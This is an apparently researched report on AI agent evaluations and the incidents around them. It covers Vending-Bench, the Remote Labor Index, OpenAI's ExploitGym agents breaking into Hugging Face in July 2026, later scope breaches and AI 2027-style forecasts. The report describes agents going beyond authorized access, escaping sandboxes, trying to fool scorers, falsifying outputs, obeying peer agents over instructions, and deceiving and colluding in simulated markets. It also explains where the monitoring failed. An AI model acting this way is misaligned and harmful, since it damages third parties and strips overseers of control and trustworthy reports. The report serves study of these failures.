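A simulation gives every model the same starting business, so it can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of better tools, which the real shops can't. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was simple, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs.

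These runs often began with a small mistake, such as misreading a delivery schedule. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the expected delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived. When it couldn't restock the machine, it decided to close the business. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the agent tried to report to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause. More likely, the agent built each new decision on an earlier false belief and never went back to check it.

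Vending-Bench 2 is a harder version of Vending-Bench that adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Each model completes five runs, each lasting one simulated year, and its score is the average final bank balance. According to TechFeed, agents start with $500 and exchange 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, using 60 to 100 million tokens. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182.

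Opus 5 multiplied its money 22-fold over a simulated year, which it couldn't have done if it forgot what it was doing. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that. Andon Labs calculated the figure ($206 a day for 302 days), and a real person might well earn less. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with Petersson's view that people could hardly do better than the agent in the real vending machine, unless skill matters much less in a small office shop.

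Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents can email, trade with and pay one another. In the 24 July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Opus 5's record average of $11,182 comes from runs in which it worked alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes it to the competitive version.

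TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 earned some of its money dishonestly, by making up bids from suppliers, ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds and breaking agreements with rival agents. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the three agents began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. Sol, one of Opus 5's rivals, suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

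Earlier Claude models varied in how honestly they traded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception the company had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and it also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier behaviour and reported that the agent found ways to justify its conduct to itself.

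Opus 4.8's lower earnings might suggest that honesty costs money in this test, but the models also differ in skill, so the comparison can't show whether it does. The instructions also matter, because agents in Vending-Bench have been told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. A model may also treat a simulated market as a game in which bluffing is allowed. The results do show that an agent can keep to a goal for a simulated year and still pursue it in ways its owner would reject. Andon Labs set the profit goal, so the dishonesty is not evidence that the agents had aims of their own.

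### Real freelance projects

A freelance job ends, and the client can refuse the work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The work includes 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The projects cover 23 fields and more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the test, reports that the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average is about 25 hours and $600, so a minority of projects are much larger.

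Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept it. According to Scale Labs, they rate the work as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard. Three evaluators judge each project independently and the majority decides. Agreement among evaluators is 94.4%. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent at least meets the standard.

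The table combines the first results, as reported in United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, with those The Decoder reported about eight months later.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
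| GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 16.1% | 39 |

The order of the first three means little, because only two projects separate them. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 19 projects, which is unlikely to be chance. The improvement since 2025 is partly due to stronger scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newest three models had them, but it doesn't separate the scaffolds' effect from the models'.

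Clients would have refused most of the agents' work for fairly basic reasons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found that the first agents often delivered files that were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format. Others left out parts of the job or sent videos that were much too short. Some deliverables were complete but looked amateurish, and some were inconsistent, such as a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. Agents did better at audio, simple images, written reports and data visualisations.

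Opus 4.6 did much worse on RLI projects than METR's software tasks would have suggested. METR put its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, about as long as the median RLI project takes a person, yet it produced acceptable work on about one project in 24. The projects cover many fields in which models have had less practice than in programming, and a person judges the whole result instead of a program checking particular features. An agent can test whether code runs, but it may be unable to tell that an animation looks clumsy.

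Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on RLI wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. They don't test whether AI can find a client, agree what the job includes or obtain the files, since somebody has already done this. In ordinary freelance work, those steps can take several conversations, and the client may change the request after seeing a draft.

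### Why the agents failed

An agent can fail because it lacks a skill, loses track of its goal, or doesn't know something a human worker would know. These failures look alike, but how the agent responds to a missing fact helps distinguish them. When an employee mentioned the onion law, Seymour Cash cancelled the contract at once, so the agents had probably lacked only that fact (though a careful manager would have checked). Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in a neighboring staff fridge, so missing context can't have been the whole problem. It accepted the correction about discount codes but went back to its old habit within days, which looks more like losing track of its goal.

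Losing track of the goal seems to be the failure that newer models have reduced most, at least in simulation. One misread delivery date could derail an early Vending-Bench agent, while Opus 5 averaged a large profit over five full simulated years. The results from real businesses are less favourable. Luna forgot its own policy, and Vendo recorded purchases it had never made. Luna started on Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model than Opus 5, so a newer model might do better. But a real shop also gets many requests at once, which Petersson says his agents still struggle to handle.

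Agents have also become more skilled, but lack of skill is still the best explanation for most rejected freelance work. Fable 5 met the professional standard on more than six times as many projects as the best agent of 2025, but still failed on about five out of six. Lack of skill could also explain why Opus 5 earned so little of the possible profit in Vending-Bench 2, even though it kept to its goal.

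Better models help less with missing context, because much of it isn't written down anywhere the agent can look. In Project Vend, Anthropic supplied some of it through software, such as a display of what each item had cost, and employees supplied the rest when they noticed a mistake. A new human manager would also start without this knowledge, but would pick some of it up from being in the office and seeing, for example, the fridge of free drinks.

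One cause doesn't fit any of these explanations. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad deals came from its training to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as a friend would. Claudius could state the profit goal and still give away a tungsten cube. Nobody had told it to be generous, and it showed no sign of having planned to be, but its training had given it a tendency that conflicted with the goal in its instructions.

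## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and other unauthorized actions

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and data sets, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. The attack came from habits the models had picked up in training, and it did far more damage than Claudius's habit of giving things away, which cost Anthropic a little money. No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this case is a much harder test of whether agents have begun to act for themselves.

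The attack is unusually well documented. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts of it, and OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

### A test that some agents could not pass

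The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to get a secret string of text called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, so many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

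About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. They were not supposed to have internet access or any contact with one another.

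### From a request for help to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service it shared with other agents. Others found the message and answered. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

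The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The agents also developed rules for shared equipment, such as a "hold" that asked others to wait and a "veto" that asked them to stop, but they did not always obey these rules. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

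On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents began extracting private data from Hugging Face, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents reached was five data sets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

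The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but that is weak evidence of restraint, because most of the others probably never found the board. Of the 533 agents active on it at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The attack faded early on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

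### Who noticed, and when

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff used a model on their own computers instead. By the time OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

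OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier.

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not recognise the board's importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
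| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It locked out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day |

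Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from this record that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

Even the alert of 19 July concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own research systems. Part of that attack came from agents running on another internal model. These agents had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. A later agent may therefore continue an earlier agent's work after the earlier one has been stopped.

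The agents went a long time without human intervention largely because nobody was watching. OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why the agents were interested in the scoring

Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes the search for solutions as a main cause. But Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored.

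Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine each run's record to see whether the agent had used the intended flaw. No honest attempt at an impossible task could pass such a check. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool it, and thought that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, might show how it worked.

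OpenAI's version of the test had no second check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The evidence for this motive comes mainly from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scoring software and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs, so at least 86 expressed both. When they assigned each agent a single main motive, it was understanding the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

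This is better evidence than Hugging Face had. Its staff could see which files the agents took, but not what they wanted from them, since a record of another run might contain both a solution and a clue to the scoring. The reasoning also fits the agents' behaviour. The agent that handed out so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs it was being tested on. It seemed to lose interest in the attack once other agents found no connection, which would be odd if it had aimed to damage Hugging Face or control as many computers as possible.

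The exact proportions are much less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, sorted the 100 agents into categories, and the researchers did not have time to check its work in detail. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents' reasons look more coherent or innocent than they were. Some agents had no clear plan and were just looking for something useful.

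A chain of thought also can't fully explain a model's behaviour, because the model can write down one reason while something else in its training determines what it does. The text can support a prediction, for example that these agents would lose interest in a target irrelevant to the test, but it can't prove that the model has no other aims. It also doesn't show what the agents would have done if passing the test had required something worse. The investigation did not cover that question or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover both, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

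### An assigned goal pursued by forbidden means

The agents' motive suggests a fairly ordinary explanation of the attack. OpenAI gave them a goal that some of them could not reach honestly, and left them in an environment with weak points. They pursued the goal in ways that OpenAI had not authorized. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

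OpenAI's review of the training supports this explanation. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it, and received a high score, so the training strengthened whatever had led it to cheat. Such attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of agents sharing information through unofficial channels also became more common, and OpenAI thinks this behavior grew out of training them to work in teams.

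The missing safeguards also made a large difference. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that adding the instructions and scaffold used in its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test was. But if the figure is roughly right, the attack is a poor guide to how the same models behave in ordinary use.

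The wording of the task was not to blame, though, because it named the only flaw the agents were allowed to use, and many of them understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues looked for this kind of awareness in only 10 to 30 records, but they found no case of an agent deciding that attacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment.

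The specification error was therefore in training, where OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting the right result by a forbidden method. This reinforced a habit that conflicted with the instructions in the task. Clearer instructions might have helped, but the ones the agents had were already fairly clear.

The evidence gives mixed support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. They expected accidents to have recognisable causes, and investigators have found several, including missed warnings and monitoring that nobody had switched on. But agents bypassing well-built controls would count against their view. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the agents found and used previously unknown flaws to escape it.

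On this account, the company that ran the test is responsible. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US law against computer break-ins, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### When agents took goals from one another

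The ordinary explanation accounts better for an agent that attacked Hugging Face to improve its own score than for the agents that gave up their own chances in order to help others.

Some experiments on the board were likely to ruin the result of whichever agent ran them. For example, an agent might risk permanently breaking the program it was being tested on to see whether an easier version would replace it. Several agents volunteered to run these experiments, and others agreed under pressure. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

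An agent that fools the scorer to get credit for its own task still counts as pursuing an assigned goal, unlike one that gives up its task so that other agents can cheat. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate tasks, and several hundred of them ended up working on a joint project that no person had assigned.

Agents also accepted one another's authority. One wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of the four patterns that led to the attack. None of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues scanned tried to alert a person, and at most six considered it.

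Coordination and persistence alone don't make the agents independent actors. They show a great deal of autonomy, but not that the agents had a goal of their own. OpenAI had trained the research model to coordinate and persist, and a team can work for days, with managers and rules, on a goal that somebody else set.

The self-sacrifice is stronger evidence because it involved a change of goal, but the change was small. Many of the agents that volunteered believed they had already spoiled their own chances by looking at the flag too early, so they had little to lose by helping the others. The new goal was still to get agents through ExploitGym, and an agent trained to cooperate could easily adopt it. The agents also didn't always put the group first. One had proposed leaving behind software that would send the others information about the scorer, but it deleted its own version minutes before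 submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its score too high.

Some agents also kept to limits that the group had not set. A few refused to join the attack. One agent proposed a polite email asking a data set's owner for access, but dropped the idea when another vetoed it as social engineering, although both were involved in a far more serious intrusion. It is hard to find one consistent purpose behind this behaviour, which looks more like a mixture of habits from training, the strongest usually being to finish the task.

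The agents seldom reasoned about avoiding detection by people, though one would expect them to hide from people if they had wanted to escape human control for its own sake. At least 96 of the records contain command results that agents falsified, but the ones the researchers found were small experiments aimed at fooling the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues caution that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

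The attack is therefore mostly a case of agents using unauthorized means to reach an assigned goal. It also shows how such behavior can become closer to independent action even if no agent starts with a purpose of its own, because each agent only has to treat another's request as a reason to act. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stop when a task is broken. Both OpenAI and Cotra, who wrote a personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence, call the attack a warning shot.

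### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published had run on 15 systems. These breaches are weaker evidence of disobedience than the Hugging Face attack because Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. An agent in a misconfigured test may mistake a real company for part of the exercise, whereas many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they knew Hugging Face was out of bounds.

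The UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, and all 19 occurred in ten of those runs. If the actions had occurred at random, they would have been spread over about 18 runs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent that has gone outside its scope once is more likely to do so again. This would fit the Hugging Face attack, in which one unauthorized step often gave agents the means to take the next.

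The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Another case that year involved access to a Medicare portal. That is more serious because access to a health insurance portal can expose personal records, whereas probing a site may get no further than its public pages.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had begun tightening its controls, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The incident was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI responded much faster. But it shows that the agents' ability to leave a restricted environment was not limited to one faulty test or one withdrawn model.

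### Whether newer models stay within scope

OpenAI later tested whether its models would keep to an authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. If this difference holds outside the test, it is good evidence for the ordinary explanation of the Hugging Face attack, because it would mean developers can train away most of this behaviour. But a result of zero doesn't rule out a low true rate. If the test had 100 cases, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a company running tens of thousands of agents at once could expect hundreds of them to go beyond their authorized targets.

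AISI got a less favourable result with an earlier, pre-release version of Astra. According to TNW, the institute checked whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an agent tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were out of scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The test ran in a simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking off.

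Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's test and much worse in AISI's. Later training may have improved Astra before its release. The two tests also measure different things. OpenAI counted how often a model went beyond its target, while AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as on how often a model tries. If both models attempted the attack in half of their runs, success rates of about 13% for Sol and 58% for Astra would produce AISI's figures. Astra would then have the higher figure because it was more skilled, even though it tried no more often than Sol.

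The improvement that OpenAI measured in Astra did not carry over reliably to the next model. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Holding back a flagship model for this reason fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that companies have a commercial interest in keeping AI under control.

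## Forecasts that extend the task-length trend

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days without human direction. Building on METR's measurements of task length, some forecasters expect AI to work alone for months, perhaps as soon as 2027, and to take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the best-known of these forecasts, a scenario called *AI 2027*, in April 2025.

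### The steps from longer tasks to automated research

If the length of tasks agents can finish keeps doubling every few months, it will pass a month and then a year. An agent that can finish a year's programming could replace the programmers at an AI company. The AI Futures Project calls such a system an automated coder, and says it will have arrived when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automated coders would speed up the development of AIs that are better at research, which would speed up research further.

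METR's data cover only the growth in task length. A forecaster who concludes from them that a company could do without its programmers must also assume that agents able to finish long test tasks no longer need people to choose and explain their tasks and correct their work. Whether research would then speed up depends on how much of it is programming rather than waiting for results and judging them.

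*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, gives the scenario's timetable. Agents would improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents would become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI would pass human level around the middle of that year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would follow by early 2028.

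### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The scenario's curve for the 80% time horizon rose faster than an exponential. A reader in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the curve reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes that August. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. Claude Mythos Preview came much closer to that forecast in May 2026, at 3.1 hours, but by then the curve was far ahead again. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reads it as reaching months of work by November 2026.

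The forecasters had already pushed back their predictions by the end of 2025. That November, the AI critic Gary Marcus claimed in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would come this decade. The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had, in large part because the group expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime.

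The dates soon moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, the group estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, it had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The August forecast relied less on METR's chart. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated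 coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

This result depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April survey. With his other two estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and 4 gives September 2027. Forecasts from uplift, time horizons and company revenue nearly agreed, which struck Kokotajlo, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

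Three months later, METR's investigation at Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took its findings to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Once it arrives, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, as quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

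The group reached this forecast in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its existing model that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027, three months away. That last result deserves the least trust, because a model that gave the observed outcome less than a 4% chance may well be flawed, and the runs that matched could share the flaw. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw but came to no strong conclusion.

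The METR report is also a narrow basis for such a large change, because it covers one company and Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but Zvi quotes its warning that it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites a skeptic who found the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is herself alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence. Zvi also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

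*AI 2027* predicted that time horizons would grow much faster than they did. It also predicted that AI would speed up research later than it has, if METR is right about Anthropic. Cotra's January forecast for 2026 looked too low within seven weeks. Some of these predictions were too fast and others too slow, so there is no simple correction to apply to the new dates. A forecast that moves by about three years after one report is also too unstable to justify planning around a single date.

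### Naam's comparison with real work

Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. To calculate such a forecast, he uses the rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubles with every gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models have been gaining 16.4 points a year on the company's own version of the index, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months, very close to the 3.6 months reported after METR's November update.

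Naam then compares these predictions with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's records of their own research work. At an 80% success rate, he finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* curve is off by a factor of more than 100.

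Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for failures in the software that agents use. He also accepts that the estimates may be correct for the benchmarks themselves, and that the scenario's authors expected some gap between test tasks and real work.

### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap arises because the two sides define human time differently. METR times people new to the material, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably for researchers who already know the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same jobs. At those ratios, a 16-minute job at OpenAI would take a contractor between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam mentions that the difference between newcomers' and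 insiders' times could be as much as tenfold, which would leave a gap of about threefold.

This correction probably matters less for longer jobs. If a contractor needs a day to understand a program, that day is most of the time spent on a one-hour repair but only a small part of a month-long project.

OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate, which could bias the result either way. The rates discussed below count a job as a success only if the agent completes it without help. If a researcher answers even one question from the agent, the job doesn't count, though it may still save an afternoon's work. METR tries to put all the necessary information in the task instructions, so its agents should have less need to ask.

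The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents working alone in October completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and fitting a curve of the kind METR uses gives a rough estimate of about 2.2 hours for the 50% horizon. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a work week is about 18 times as long, so at a 50% success rate the gap is little more than half of Naam's figure of 33.

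The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since his uses adjusted data and this one doesn't. The table repeats the calculation with OpenAI's rates for March, 23% and 13%.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

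The 50% horizon for real work at OpenAI grew almost as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which fits Naam's claim that the gap is widening. The 80% result is fragile, however, because it lies far below the task lengths used to calculate it. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time between seven and eight months, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

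Naam's comparison therefore doesn't provide a fixed rate for converting test results into real work. For forecasts, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. If the gap keeps widening, the delay could be much longer.

### How long until a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, so a starting horizon of H hours must double log₂(167/H) times to reach it. The table uses two starting horizons at an 80% success rate, METR's 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview and Naam's 16 minutes for OpenAI. For each, it multiplies the number of doublings by three possible doubling times.

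| Starting point | Doublings needed | Every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 5.8 | 21 months (February 2028) | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| 16 minutes, October 2026 | 9.3 | 33 months (July 2029) | 37 months (November 2029) | 65 months (March 2032) |

Naam reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview four hours instead of 3.1, but this would bring the forecast in the first row forward by only one to three months. Accepting a 50% success rate makes a much larger difference. If Astra could complete tasks that take a work week at that rate in September 2026, month-long tasks are only about two doublings away. At 3.6 or 4 months per doubling, an agent would complete them in spring 2027. METR put the same milestone in 2030 when it extended the original long-run trend. Forecasters who disagree about the date may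 therefore be assuming different success rates.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the 50% standard a low bar and notes that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. Even at an 80% success rate, one month-long project in five would fail, and it could take someone days to discover the failure.

Every date in the table assumes a constant doubling time. The seven-month figure is the long-run average, but recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This favours the shorter doubling times if companies can keep improving these models at the same rate.

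The dates also depend on the 80% horizon growing as fast as the 50% horizon, and the OpenAI figures give some reason to doubt that it does. They depend on success on tasks of a few hours predicting success on month-long ones, but METR considers its May suite unreliable above 16 hours. They don't account for any deliberate slowdown, even though OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

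The two rows also describe slightly different achievements. In the first, a month means a newcomer's month on a self-contained task, while in the second it probably means a month of work by someone who already knows the project. The second is more demanding, which is one reason its dates are later.

### A longer horizon may not save much human work

An agent that can finish month-long tasks 50% or even 80% of the time still needs people for some of the work, and as METR warns, the remaining failures are likely to be harder to resolve.

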